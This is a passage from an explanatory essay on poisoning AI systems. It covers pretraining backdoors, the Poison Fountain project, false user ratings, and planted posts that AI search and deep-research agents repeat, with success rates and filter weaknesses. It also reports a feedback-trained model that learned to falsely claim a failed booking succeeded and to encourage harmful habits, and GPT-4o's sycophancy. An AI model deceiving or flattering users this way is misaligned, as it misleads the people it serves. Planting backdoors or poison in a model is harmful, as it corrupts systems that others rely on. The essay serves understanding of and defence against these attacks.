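### Why 250 documents do not ruin a model

AND Magazine's *Why We Should Be Worried About AI* claimed that 250 documents can "permanently corrupt" any AI model. According to The Backdash's *There reportedly is now a “Poison Fountain”*, the research suggests that a few malicious documents "completely damage" a model's performance. Both claims go well beyond what the experiment showed, because the poisoned models produced gibberish only after the trigger, which a customer would almost never type.

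Souly and colleagues also gave the model they had poisoned to switch to German eight standard tests of knowledge, reasoning and language, and it scored within one percentage point of the clean model on each. Further training on clean data gradually weakened the backdoor.

General damage follows a different rule. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, trained pairs of models with between 135 million and 1.3 billion parameters, one of each pair on clean data and the other on partly poisoned data. They then compared the models' perplexity on clean text, where a lower figure means better predictions. If Δ is the relative increase caused by the poison and ε is the poison's share of the training tokens, their results roughly follow a power law:

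Δ ≈ C × ε^a

C and a depend on the model's size and how long it has trained. If a is 1, halving the poison's share halves the damage. The same 420,000 poisoned tokens would then do a forty-third as much damage in a dataset of 260 billion tokens as in one of 6 billion. If a were 0.5, they would do about a seventh as much. In both cases, a fixed number of poisoned documents does less general harm as the dataset grows, whereas the backdoor did not weaken with dataset size.

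In the simplest theory, the damage shrinks even faster. The clean model's error is like a valley, with the fully trained model at the bottom. A little poison moves the model sideways by a distance proportional to ε. The ground near the bottom is almost flat, so the error rises only with the square of that distance. This means a is 2, and a tenth of the poison does a hundredth of the damage. The real models did not follow this rule, and their values of a were usually not whole numbers. Halder and colleagues think this is because of rare patterns that a model learns slowly, but for language models this is still a hypothesis.

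The experiments tested only poison (gibberish or unexpected French) that always followed a fixed trigger, so the models could learn to confine the bad behaviour to that trigger. Protesters might do more general harm per token by scattering errors through ordinary-looking text.

### Backdoors in agents and opinions that fade

Producing gibberish is about the simplest behaviour a poisoner could plant. In its summary of the 250-document study, Anthropic left open whether the pattern holds for larger models or for harder behaviours such as writing insecure code. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) likewise says that the study does not prove that 250 documents could make one of the strongest models leak private data.

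In October 2026, Hu, Hu and colleagues tested a harder attack in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*. They tried to poison a model's training data so that it would later run a harmful command when it met a trigger. They trained models with up to 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of which were poisoned, and then used clean data to turn the models into agents, which carry out tasks by running commands on a computer. They gave each agent 32 attempts at every test task and counted the attack as a success if the agent produced the harmful command at least once.

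The attack succeeded on 92.7% of tasks in the largest model and 13.1% in the smallest (600 million parameters) when the trigger could occur naturally in a user's request. When the trigger was a rare string of characters, the rates were 10.5% and 2.1%. Larger models were easier to poison, at least in this size range.

The researchers tested smaller doses only with the rare trigger and only in single training runs. The success rate fell from 20.0% at the full dose to 1.4% with 2,500 poisoned documents. The backdoor mostly failed, even by a lenient measure of success and with ten times as many documents as Souly and colleagues needed to make a model produce gibberish. The number of documents required depends on what the poisoner wants the model to do.

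At the full dose, the poison was about 100 million tokens, or roughly half a million documents. The largest models averaged 58.5% on general tests with the poison and 58.3% without it, so it had no visible effect on their general ability.

Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, tested whether poisoned training data can change a model's opinions. They trained models on data that included short texts favouring Citroën over Renault, Boeing over Airbus, or Pfizer over Moderna. They then measured how often each model assigned a higher probability to a statement praising the favoured company than to the same statement with the names swapped.

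| Model with 1.3 billion parameters | No poison | 0.001% poison | 0.1% poison |
|---|---|---|---|
| After pretraining | 52.5% | 63.7% | 71.5% |
| After clean training as an assistant | 51.3% | 53.6% | 54.0% |

The smaller dose was about half a million tokens, or 10,000 comments of 50 tokens each. It shifted the pretrained model noticeably, but little of the shift survived the training that made the model an assistant. More of it survived in smaller models, whereas the agents' backdoors grew stronger with model size. One possible reason for the difference is that ordinary training data contain a lot about Boeing and Airbus but nothing about a secret trigger.

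A protester who wants chatbots to repeat a claim is therefore more likely to succeed if the claim is about a subject nobody else has written about. Even then, planting the claim in pretraining data is slower and less certain to work than publishing posts that chatbots can find when they answer a question.

### Poison Fountain

In January 2026, a project called Poison Fountain began asking website owners to feed AI crawlers faulty computer code. An unnamed insider told the technology news site The Register that the project's members work for major US AI companies, according to *Engineers Deploy “Poison Fountain” That Scrambles Brains of AI Systems* (Landymore, 2026). Red Hot Cyber reported that five people were involved and that only some of them worked at such companies. The organisers are anonymous, so outsiders cannot easily check these accounts.

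They say they are motivated by a fear, shared with the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton, that machine intelligence threatens humanity, and they want to "inflict damage on machine intelligence systems". The insider argued that nobody can stop the technology now that it has spread around the world, so weapons are the only option left.

Participating website owners add links that lead crawlers to code containing logic errors and other bugs. The organisers describe the supply of this code as practically endless. They hope developers will train on the code and end up with worse models.

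SC Media's *Poison Fountain initiative aims to disrupt AI training data* reported that the project was inspired by research on how little malicious data a poisoner needs, and Red Hot Cyber traced the idea to the 250-document study. That study is a poor guide to this plan because buggy code without a trigger is meant to make models worse in general, which makes its share of the data important. Poison making up 0.1% of the training data did not lower the general test scores of Hu and colleagues' agents, and for a large model even that share can be more than a billion tokens.

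The comparison may somewhat understate Poison Fountain's potential effect. Code is only part of a training set, so the same amount of poisoned text would make up a larger share of the code than of the whole set. The bugs also aren't tied to a trigger, so their effects wouldn't be limited to prompts that contain one. But a developer can run code and discard whatever fails its tests, although many programs come without tests and a subtle error may pass them. A company can also download the poisoned code, which is open to every crawler, and train a filter to recognise it.

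Landymore wrote that it was unclear how many sites would join or whether companies could easily remove the code. Nobody appears to have published evidence since that many sites joined, that any developer trained on the code or that a model got worse. In August, TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini* described a growing online movement, but a larger movement would not necessarily do more damage.

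Poison Fountain also makes no demand that an AI company could meet while still building AI, and its organisers seem to want the harm itself rather than a concession. Some people discussing the project imagined a different arrangement, in which companies that pay for data get clean text and those that take it without permission get poisoned text. That would be data leverage in the usual sense, because a company could avoid the harm by paying.

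### Altered images

Visual artists were poisoning data before Poison Fountain existed. Many use Nightshade, a program that makes barely noticeable changes to an image, meant to teach an image generator the wrong thing about what the image shows. Nightshade targets particular subjects, such as dogs, more than the model as a whole. A related program, Glaze, is defensive and makes it harder to train a model to imitate an artist's style. Researchers at the University of Chicago built both.

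Neither Glaze nor Nightshade is reliable protection. In 2024, other researchers showed that ordinary techniques, such as enlarging an image with AI software, could remove much of Glaze's protection. LightShed, a detector published in 2025, recognised nearly all Nightshade images in its creators' tests and could undo much of the alteration. An artist can use a better program for new work but cannot update copies that a company has already collected, so the company can wait for somebody to break the old protection.

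### What filters catch

A poisoned web page has to pass several stages before it affects a model, and most pages, poisoned or not, fail. Graf and colleagues studied what would happen to poison posted in public comment sections. They replaced comments in saved web pages with their own text, rather than posting on real sites, and ran the pages through the filters used to build Dolma 3, a public training dataset.

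Of about 182,000 pages, 3.4% had a comment section. The program that extracts a page's text kept 71.9% of the inserted comments. Three filters then ran in sequence. Simple rules about length, repetition and odd symbols passed 28.8% of the remaining pages, a check for English passed 40.4% of those, and a quality filter passed 47.1% of the rest, for a combined 5.5%. Multiplying all the stages gives a 0.13% chance that an attempt on a random page ends up in the training data. Getting 250 poisoned documents through would therefore take attempts on about 190,000 random pages, most of which have no comment section. A spammer with automated tools might manage that, but a group of annoyed users is unlikely to take it on.

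These filters mostly rejected pages for reasons other than the poison. Pages with their original comments passed at a rate of 7.2%, not significantly different from the 5.5% for poisoned pages. Deduplication, which removes repeated documents, made no difference, presumably because two pages with the same comment are still different documents. AI companies' private filters may be better or worse.

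A filter also has to catch far more of the poison to prevent a backdoor than to limit general damage. Suppose protesters get 2,500 poisoned documents into a dataset and a filter finds 90% of them. If the harm is proportional to the poison's share of the data, the filter has prevented about 90% of it. But 250 documents remain, and that many were enough to create the gibberish backdoor. Hu and colleagues conclude that filters would need to catch nearly all the poison, and their own is hard to detect because it reads like ordinary technical writing.

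Developers could be stricter about sources instead. Graf and colleagues suggest removing comments before training, giving less weight to sites where anyone can post without logging in, and comparing copies of a page over time to spot sudden additions. Nobody has shown how well these measures would work against poison, and they would also discard much honest writing.

Some developers use a model to rewrite web pages before training on them. In Graf and colleagues' tests, this removed gibberish and similar crude poison but kept about two thirds of the false claims. False claims are harder to detect than random symbols because a fluent sentence can be false without looking unusual.

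Further training has had mixed success in removing backdoors from poisoned models. Souly and colleagues nearly eliminated the German-switching backdoor in their 6.9-billion-parameter model by fine-tuning it on German questions with English answers. In GPT-3.5 Turbo, 100 such examples cut the backdoor's success rate to below 30%. But those examples directly opposed the planted behaviour, so a developer would have to know about the backdoor to write them. Hu and colleagues' largest agent received only general clean training, and the natural trigger's success rate was 92.0% after the first stage and 92.7% after the last.

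*Homeopathic Learning* (2026) reports that adding clean data to a poisoned fine-tuning set can strengthen the poison's effect, at least in small models. For agents, Hu and colleagues recommend checking commands before they run. This can stop a harmful action even if nobody has found the poison, but it doesn't prevent false statements in a chatbot's answers.

Anthropic nevertheless considers poisoning "somewhat defense-favored". An attacker has to commit to the text first, and the developer can then inspect both the dataset and the finished model. It thinks attackers find it harder to get any documents into the training data than to write enough of them.

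### When removing poison amounts to a strike

If a company finds and deletes poisoned data, the model trains as if the poisoners had contributed nothing. How much this harms the company depends on what the poisoners would otherwise have written.

A programmer who has posted 100 answers might make ten of them subtly wrong. If the AI company identifies those ten, it loses ten answers, the same as if the programmer had deleted them. If it can't tell which are wrong and excludes the whole account, it loses the 90 good ones too. The effect is then the same as a complete data strike, except that the programmer also had to invent plausible mistakes.

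Someone who writes poison only for the campaign deprives the company of even less. If the company removes the poison, its dataset is the same as it would have been without the campaign, and it pays only for the filtering. This probably applies to most Poison Fountain participants, because their real pages stay available to crawlers. The company might exclude an entire site to be safe, but the site's owner could have asked for that in robots.txt.

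Filtering also removes good documents by mistake, though a large developer can tolerate some loss. In a collection of 100 million documents, a filter that wrongly rejects 1% would discard a million sound ones, a much smaller share than the 8% Fan and colleagues removed without measurable harm. As with strikes, the loss would matter more in a narrow subject, where a company may have few other sources.

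Poisoning may have one advantage over a strike. A strike removes only the strikers' data, whereas poisoning can make a company distrust data from people who took no part. If a few dozen members of a specialist forum posted convincing errors, a developer that couldn't find the errors might drop the whole forum from its training data. The poisoners would then have removed other members' work without asking them.

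## False ratings and other poisoned feedback

A poisoned web page has to be crawled and pass several filters before a model can learn from it. Ratings go directly to the company through its product and feed into post-training, which a developer can repeat within weeks. But users who rate answers have less freedom than people who write web pages, because a thumbs-up can only endorse an answer the model has already written.

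### What users hand over with a rating

AI companies get feedback from how people use their products as well as from rating buttons. When a code assistant suggests a few lines, programmers accept, ignore or correct them, and the company can learn something about the suggestion from each reaction.

Since 24 April 2026, Microsoft's GitHub has by default trained models on data from people with free or individual paid plans for its Copilot assistant, including the suggestions they accept or modify, their ratings and the code around the cursor. GitHub first tried this with data from Microsoft employees, after which programmers accepted more of Copilot's suggestions in several programming languages. This supports the first premise of data leverage, that companies depend on data their users produce. Users who opt out withhold all of this data, including their ratings, and GitHub does not use data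 from its business plans.

At the big chatbot companies, opting out of training does not cover conversations that the user rates. According to OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*, ChatGPT users who opt out keep their new conversations out of training, but if they then rate an answer, OpenAI may train on the entire conversation. Under Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice*, users who turn off the Keep Activity setting withhold their future chats from model training, but if they send feedback, Google also collects up to the last 24 hours of their chats, including uploaded files. Human reviewers read this material, and Google keeps it for up to three years.

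Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?* states that the company stores rated conversations for up to five years and may train on them. Anthropic used to train on consumers' chats only if they had opted in. Wheeler (2025), in *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage*, reported that the company would now train on these chats unless consumers opted out, and that it could still use content they sent as feedback.

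Under these rules, a user on a data strike who presses thumbs-down to complain may give the company the conversation that the strike was supposed to withhold. The terms also allow the company to train on this data without committing it to do so, so users can't tell whether a particular rating affected a model.

### How a rating changes a model

Some newer methods of preference training learn directly from the ratings, without the second model that predicts people's choices. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) needs pairs of answers with one marked as preferred, while Kahneman-Tversky optimisation (KTO) needs only a thumbs-up or thumbs-down on a single answer.

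Both methods compare the model in training with a copy of the model as it was before. For each rated answer, they calculate:

r = log(new model's probability of giving the answer / old model's probability)

If the old model gave the answer 2% of the time and the new one gives it 4% of the time, r is the natural logarithm of 2, or about 0.69. If nothing has changed, r is zero. DPO adjusts the model's weights to raise r for the preferred answer relative to r for the rejected one. KTO raises r after a thumbs-up and lowers it after a thumbs-down. It does this by reducing a quantity called the loss, which for a thumbs-up is:

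loss = 1 − σ(β × (r − z))

Here z measures how far the model as a whole has moved from the old one, β is a constant that the developer chooses, and σ maps any number into the range from 0 to 1. For a thumbs-down, the part inside the outer brackets changes sign. σ flattens out at both ends, which limits the effect of a single rating on r. A group therefore gains influence mainly by submitting many ratings that push in the same direction.

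A few consistent ratings can have a large effect on a rare subject because hardly any other ratings contradict them. Suppose that 200 of 2,000 ratings favour the claim that some invented animal exists, while the other 1,800 concern recipes and essays. Those 1,800 mostly change how the model writes about recipes and essays, which leaves the 200 ratings about the animal unopposed. Another 10,000 recipe ratings would make little difference. But 200 people trying to make the model recommend terrible recipes would be competing with everyone who rated recipes honestly. Souly and colleagues found a similar pattern with backdoors, where the number of poisoned documents mattered more than their share of the training data.

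Users who want to reward a false answer must first get the model to give it.

### Two hundred false ratings

*LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025, revised 2026) tested whether someone with only an ordinary user's access could overcome this obstacle. The team, mostly from MIT, used two open models with 7 billion parameters, Zephyr and Qwen 2.5, and mainly reported results for Zephyr. The simulated user could write prompts and rate the answers, but not write the answers.

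Prompts designed to elicit false statements succeeded in 68% of attempts with Zephyr, 47% with Qwen and 43% with OpenAI's much stronger GPT-5. The researchers did not go on to train GPT-5 on the ratings.

They then trained the model with KTO on a mix of 200 poisoned examples and 1,800 ordinary ones from a public dataset. In one test, the model chose between a true and a false statement, or between secure and insecure code. In another, it answered in its own words, and GPT-4o judged whether the answer contained the poison. The table shows how often the model gave the answer that the false ratings had favoured.

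| Subject of the false ratings | Choice between two options | Answer in its own words |
|---|---|---|
| Invented animals | 51% or 65%, depending on the user's prompts | No lasting effect |
| False financial news | 80.7% | No lasting effect |
| Insecure code | 53% | 60% |

Before training, the model had chosen the false statement 5% of the time for the animals and 34% for the news. Since there were only two options, random guessing would pick the false one 50% of the time. The 51% result for the animals therefore means that the model no longer favoured either the truth or the falsehood. The news result is stronger, because the model chose the false headlines far more often than chance.

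However, people usually ask chatbots open questions, and the false facts and headlines had no lasting effect on the model's answers to these, even when the researchers used 5,000 examples, 40% of them poisoned. In a preliminary test with 10,000 examples, half of them poisoned, the model gave poisoned answers 16% of the time. The paper's claim that ordinary users can insert new facts into a model is therefore true mostly of multiple-choice questions.

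Insecure code was the exception. In 60% of its answers, the model wrote code that didn't check whether it had connected to the genuine website, which can let somebody intercept the data. Hillel and colleagues suggest that ratings can more easily make a model favour something it can already do than overturn what it knows. If so, protesters would have more success reinforcing bad behaviour a chatbot already shows than teaching it something new.

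To measure an upper bound, the researchers also gave the simulated attacker direct access to the training data, so it could write the false answers as well as the ratings. The model then chose the falsehood in 97% of two-option questions and stated it in 93% of open ones. These figures show that preference training can change what a model presents as fact as well as its tone, but customers don't have this access. Attackers who could only rate answers had no lasting effect, so a company gets considerable protection from letting users rate answers without writing them.

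The model's general ability barely changed. Its score on a short test of knowledge in many subjects fell from 63.2% to 62.9% with direct access, and stayed at around 60% when an ordinary user supplied false ratings about animals. A company that checked only such scores would miss the poisoning. The result also suggests that a few false ratings on one subject won't make a model worse in general.

Adding honest ratings did little to reduce the effect of the false ones. With 100 poisoned examples about financial news and 10,000 ordinary ones, the model still chose the false headline 73% of the time.

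The training method made a much bigger difference. When the researchers replaced KTO with DPO, the figures for invented animals were 11% in the two-option test and 5% in open answers. Hillel and colleagues call these results comparable to KTO's, but the effect in the two-option test was far smaller than with KTO. Protesters usually would not know which method a company uses, and commercial systems may have safeguards that the open models lack.

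### Edited code suggestions

Before the MIT study, *FDI* (Sun, Du and colleagues, 2024) examined feedback to code assistants. The researchers built their own test systems because experimenting on a commercial product could have harmed its users. One was a small model, with 350 million parameters, that they trained further on five successive batches of simulated user feedback. They made this feedback from open-source code, treating the second half of each piece as a user's correction of the assistant's suggestion.

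Nine poisoned samples among 85,082 were enough to plant a behaviour triggered by a certain piece of code. Of the three behaviours tested, outputting insecure code appeared in 69% of attempts, displaying an advertisement in 21% and recommending a fake software package in 29%. With about ten times as many poisoned samples, each appeared in at least 94% of attempts.

Nine is far fewer than the 200 examples in the MIT study, but the two numbers reflect different kinds of access. Someone who corrects a code suggestion writes part of the training text, which is closer to the MIT researchers' direct access than to pressing a thumbs-up button. The planted behaviours also had specific triggers and faced little competition from honest feedback.

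Sun and colleagues calculated that about ten accounts could manipulate a system with 100,000 users who share their data. This assumes that every account contributes equally and that the company trains on all the feedback it receives.

At the lowest dose, the effect faded when the poisoning stopped. Two of the three behaviours had disappeared after one round of training on clean feedback, and the third after two. Poisoning a later batch brought them back. At a hundred times that dose, two of the behaviours still appeared in more than 90% of attempts after four clean rounds. Fading helps protesters who want to bargain, because they could offer to stop in return for a concession, and the damage from a small campaign would then mostly fade. But they would have to keep the campaign going for as long as the dispute lasted.

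Another test system stored users' corrected code and showed the model similar examples when somebody made a request. This requires no retraining, so a correction can take effect as soon as the system stores it. The system accepted 88 of 94 malicious corrections. Between 0.6% and 8.8% of related requests then produced the behaviour the attacker wanted, depending on the instruction hidden in the correction and the search method.

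### The flattering GPT-4o update

The best evidence that ratings can affect a commercial chatbot comes from a mistake by OpenAI. On 24 and 25 April 2025, the company released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, which had 500 million weekly users. The updated model flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company trains its models with several reward signals, which score answers for qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like them. The update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. This signal probably amplified the flattery, because users sometimes prefer answers that agree with them. OpenAI also changed how the model used memory and recent data, and it thought the changes together had weakened the main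 reward signal, which had been keeping flattery in check. The ratings were therefore probably one of several causes, and OpenAI did not publish a measurement of their separate effect.

OpenAI also relied on misleading ratings when it decided to release the update. Some of its expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but a small group of users who tried it seemed to like it, and OpenAI chose to follow the users' ratings. By the Sunday after the release, the company had noticed a problem. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about 24 hours.

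This shows that ordinary ratings can help shift a model that hundreds of millions of people use. Many of these users liked being agreed with, so nobody had to organise them or ask them to lie. It is much weaker evidence about what a small group could do, because the ratings of a few thousand protesters would be diluted by everyone else's unless the protesters chose a subject that few others rate.

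OpenAI then made ratings less decisive. It added tests for flattery to its release process and promised to block releases over behavioural problems, such as deception or an unsuitable personality, even when user tests look good. It also decided to give more weight to its expert testers and planned a trial phase for volunteers before some releases. OpenAI said in its first statement on the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it was changing how it uses feedback to give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. It did not stop using ratings, and its terms still allow it to train on them.

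In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) repeatedly trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. Despite its earlier safety training, the model learned to claim that it had booked a ticket when the booking had failed, because users who heard about the error gave it worse ratings. In therapy-like conversations, it learned to encourage harmful habits in users who wanted to hear that their habits were fine.

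The model learned this even when only 2% of the simulated users rewarded such encouragement. It used details about their personalities to identify them and mostly behaved normally with everyone else. Similarly, if protesters' prompts differ noticeably from other people's, their ratings might teach a model to behave badly mainly towards them, and the company's other customers would hardly notice.

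### What defences cost honest users

Companies can look for poisoned feedback before they train on it, but general-purpose detectors have performed badly. Sun and colleagues tried three of them on their code assistant's feedback. When the feedback contained no poison, two of the detectors discarded 35% and 46% of it. The third discarded only 2%, but when the researchers added poison, it found only 2–3% of the malicious samples.

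In one test, the first detector caught 44% of the malicious samples and discarded 45% of the honest ones, which is about as good as picking samples at random. It discarded about 90 honest samples for each malicious one it caught.

Sun and colleagues suggest judging the users as well. A company could exclude suspicious accounts, or collect feedback from verified users and reject any that differs too much from it. This should make a campaign harder, because its organisers would need accounts with a convincing history. But the company might also reject honest feedback from newcomers, people who prefer not to verify their identity and people with unusual needs. For example, a doctor who keeps correcting a chatbot on a rare disease may look much like a protester who keeps submitting the same false correction.

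Privacy rules complicate these checks. Anthropic separates feedback from the user's identity before using it, and Google disconnects reviewed feedback from the user's account. Both companies could screen accounts before this step, but if they discovered a campaign only afterwards, they would probably find it harder to remove all of one person's ratings.

Developers can also use an AI model to remove harmful rated conversations from the training data. Williams and colleagues found that this reduced the bad behaviour somewhat, but sometimes led the trained model to learn subtler manipulation. Mixing safety examples into the training data helped less, yet it improved the model's scores on safety tests, which could make a developer think the problem had gone away.

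Human reviewers may recognise a false claim that software misses, but they have to read users' conversations to do so. Expert testers can catch a general change such as flattery before release, and some of OpenAI's testers nearly did. But testers are unlikely to ask about an obscure subject that a small group has chosen to target.

A company could also stop training on public ratings and rely on paid raters, but it would lose a cheap source of information about real use. OpenAI notes that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, so users who report genuine mistakes would lose some influence along with the protesters.

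### What protesters could do with ratings

There may never have been a public campaign of false ratings against an AI company. The closest precedent is in Li and colleagues' 2019 survey, where some respondents, each acting alone, had used fake accounts and fake data in protest.

The simplest campaign, in which everyone presses thumbs-down on every answer, would probably achieve little. A company can easily spot accounts that rate every answer down, and such ratings don't favour one kind of answer over another. To make a model worse in general, the protesters would have to outweigh a large share of the honest ratings.

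A campaign on one narrow subject would need far fewer people. One determined user could have supplied all 200 false ratings in the MIT experiments. But the company might never train on those ratings, and if it did, the most likely result would be a model that does worse on multiple-choice questions about that subject. A model that wrote insecure code would be more noticeable, but it would harm programmers who had nothing to do with the dispute.

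The company also decides when to use the ratings. It can collect them for months, wait for a campaign to recruit in public, and then leave out all ratings from the accounts or on the subjects involved.

Users could instead coordinate honest ratings. If several hundred thousand people agreed to press thumbs-down whenever ChatGPT flattered them, they would be giving OpenAI accurate information about what they want. A filter for false ratings should let most of these through, and OpenAI would have less reason to fight the campaign. But users could only ask for changes in how the model answers, not for OpenAI to cancel a contract or pay the people whose posts it trained on. Each rating may also give the company another conversation to train on.

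## Fabricated posts that AI search repeats

A false post can reach a chatbot's users through retrieval, while false ratings and poisoned training documents have no effect unless a company trains a model on them. DuckDuckGo, a search engine marketed on privacy, says its Search Assist feature scans the web for relevant content, generates a short answer from it and links to one or two sources.

A false post can appear in AI search answers within days. The false answer usually disappears if the author deletes the post or the search company blocks it, but copies of the post on other sites can make the answer persist.

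In February 2026, a BBC technology journalist got ChatGPT, Gemini and Google's AI search tools to praise the journalist's made-up talent for eating hot dogs. Schneier (2026) discussed the stunt in a post on his security blog titled *Poisoning AI Training Data*, though the chatbots had probably looked the claim up rather than learned it in training. A reader who had tried something similar on DuckDuckGo commented that retrieved text took precedence over what the model had learned.

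Many accounts of such cases confuse retrieval with training. The OECD's *DuckDuckGo AI Spreads False Trump Death Story After Reddit Data Poisoning* (2026), an AI-generated entry in the organisation's incident monitor, attributes the result of the best-known protest of this kind to poisoned training data, but the models involved had almost certainly never trained on the story.

### r/PoisonAI and the president's rabies

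An anonymous Reddit user founded the forum r/PoisonAI in January 2026. The moderator told the Brazilian magazine Exame (2026) that hatred of generative AI was the only reason for founding it. Members post absurd claims, such as that vanilla soy lattes are legally three-bean soup, and treat them as true in their replies.

The forum grew quickly, but reports of its size differ. *DuckDuckGo's AI falsely claimed Donald Trump died of rabies* (Tom's Guide) put it at 45,000 subscribers after the June incident. Exame reported 34,000 members in mid-August, and four days later *Poison groups are ‘lobotomising’ AI systems* (AdNews, 2026) reported 46,000 followers. Exame's figure was probably out of date or a count of something else, since the forum is unlikely to have lost a quarter of its members and regained them within two months.

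The members' favourite made-up story was that Vice President JD Vance had died of rabies. One post gave his age as 205 and claimed that Donald Trump had died of rabies too, on 7 June, after Vance bit him. In the post, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the health secretary, had promised that the bite would make Trump immortal.

By 25 June, Search Assist was presenting Trump's death as fact. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1644* (2026), it cited an article on the site WKNA49 and an unrelated ABC News report. The ABC report was about an Ohio man who really had died of rabies. Gândul's *Funcția AI a DuckDuckGo spune utilizatorilor că Trump și Vance au murit* described WKNA49 as an imitation newsroom that published automated content and copied several of the forum's jokes. The site looked like a local broadcaster's, and Tom's Guide took it for one. The Brave browser's AI assistant also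 repeated the story.

Teddy Ferdinand, a security specialist quoted by Exame, thinks repetition makes AI search systems easy to fool. Ten pages that copy one Reddit post are still one source, but software may treat them as ten confirmations. He also describes a kind of information laundering, in which an AI answer restates a false forum claim in neutral prose with references, without warning signs such as an anonymous author and bad writing.

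The wording of the question probably helped too. One screenshot shows the answer to a search for when Trump died of rabies, which assumes that he did. Millions of pages discuss Trump, but before June hardly any can have mentioned rabies too, so the fabricated ones had little competition. For the same reason, a small collective can influence a classifier by using a rare signal. AdNews reported that the false answer also appeared when people asked only whether the president was dead. That is more worrying, because someone could ask that without having heard the joke.

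DuckDuckGo admitted that it had been fooled, corrected the answer and promised to update Search Assist. Brave replied that search engines and AI systems are not "oracles of truth" and that users should check the sources. It added that results may reflect fabricated articles until the context becomes clear.

Press coverage can supply that context. Once news sites had reported the hoax, a search for Trump and rabies would find articles explaining that the claim was false, so the publicity that made the campaign famous also made AI search less likely to repeat the claim.

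### The late Dr. Poi Sonai

Forum users also invented a person, Dr. Poi Sonai, whose name sounds like "Doctor Poison AI". His obituary on r/PoisonAI described him as an expert on language models who tipped generously, made a good grilled cheese sandwich and invented the seahorse emoji, which does not exist, though many people are sure they remember it.

By August, a Google search for the name produced an AI Overview, the generated summary that Google puts above its search results. It gave the meme's origin, listed its themes and cited Doctoralia, a site for booking medical appointments. The summary correctly described Sonai as a fictional character and an internet joke, though Exame treated the result as a success for the forum.

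Reddit has taken no action against the forum. A spokesperson told AdNews that the forum was "clearly satire" and would not generally count as misleading under the current policy, which prohibits AI-generated content that deliberately deceives people about real events. The rule is sensible for people who visit the forum and can see that everyone there is joking, but it does little for people who read the same claim in a search summary, where the forum's name may appear only in a link, or not at all if the summary cites a copy.

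### Thirteen words on somebody else's page

The rabies case is one incident, and nobody knows how many of the forum's other stories failed. Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov (2026) of Cornell Tech measured success rates in a controlled experiment in *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content*, first released in May. Deep-research agents are AI systems that answer a question by running many web searches and writing a report with citations.

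The researchers gave five such systems 176 questions on 11 topics, including restaurants, antivirus software and how to cancel a subscription. In three open systems, STORM, Co-STORM and OmniThink, between 17% and 23% of the pages retrieved came from sites with user-generated content, mostly Reddit. For the two commercial products, the researchers could see only the citations. User-generated content made up 12.1% of citations in Google's Gemini Deep Research and 0.4% (three of 748) in OpenAI's Deep Research. OpenAI's system may still have retrieved pages that it didn't cite.

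The same pages kept coming up for different questions. OmniThink retrieved one YouTube video for all 11 questions in a group about comparing products. Someone who adds text to such a page can influence answers to many questions without knowing how anyone will phrase them. The researchers chose topics on which people often consult forums, so these figures don't describe web searches in general.

To avoid deceiving real people, the team posted nothing online. Their software intercepted the search results on the way to the three open systems and added about 13 words recommending an invented product, service or business. The table shows what happened when they altered one page per topic.

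| System | Search returned the altered page | Report named the invention, all runs | Report named it when the page was returned |
|---|---|---|---|
| STORM | 76.2% | 37.1% | 48.6% |
| Co-STORM | 60.6% | 30.7% | 50.6% |
| OmniThink | 57.4% | 21.7% | 37.8% |

The 38–51% range in the abstract matches the last column, which counts only the runs in which the search found the page. Across all runs, the success rate was 22–37%, which is still high for one sentence on one page.

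The added sentence made up about a third of the short extract the search engine supplied for the page, which may have made it unusually prominent. The researchers then gave the systems whole Reddit threads instead, adding a longer text to three threads per topic. The planted words were at most 4% of what the systems retrieved, and the reports named the invention in 18–31% of all runs.

Success varied by subject. When the search returned the altered page, an invented alternative to a roadside assistance club appeared in 45–100% of reports, depending on the system, but an invented cryptocurrency appeared in no more than 30%. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the model is more likely to reject unknown cryptocurrencies. If they are right, plausible recommendations should spread more easily than stories about a 205-year-old vice president. Each topic had only a few runs, so the differences are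 rough estimates.

In another test with 460 questions about medical supplements, Co-STORM recommended a nonexistent compound in 10% of its reports. These questions were more varied than those in the other tests, and the search returned altered text for only about a fifth of them.

All three open systems used GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, and a stronger model might judge its sources better. The researchers could not test the commercial products without publishing false text on the live web. Some evidence suggests that those products are vulnerable too. Marketplace's *How easy is it to game AI search results?* (2026) reported in October that a researcher had invented a deodorant brand and gotten ChatGPT to recommend it over real ones.

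### Why the planted text is hard to filter

Zhang and colleagues first tried the simplest defence, blocking eight major sites with user-generated content. This stops any attack that relies on those sites but also removes their honest advice. Co-STORM's average number of sources fell from 12.5 to 10.2 per question, while another model's rating of its reports barely changed, from 4.30 to 4.26 out of 5. The researchers conclude that blocking degrades the reports. Their measurements show very little harm, but they argue that such ratings are poor at detecting the loss of first-hand experience. Blocking might do more harm on questions that only forum users can answer.

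Filters that flag clumsy, hard-to-predict text as malicious did not work, because the planted sentences were more fluent than ordinary Reddit comments. Such a filter would tend to remove the real comments and keep the advertisement.

Checking the finished report worked no better. Only a sentence or two had changed, so a manipulated report resembled the clean report on the same question more closely than clean reports on the same topic resembled one another. A company could also have a language model inspect every retrieved page, which would increase model calls in the open systems by 33–61%. The researchers calculated this increase but did not measure how much planted text the check would catch.

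The researchers also left out human moderators, who might delete a planted comment before any search engine indexed it. Forums usually rely on both moderators and votes to limit bad posts, but the researchers think downvotes make little or no difference to the bots that search Reddit, according to the Polish magazine Krytyka Polityczna.

### Protesters and peptide sellers

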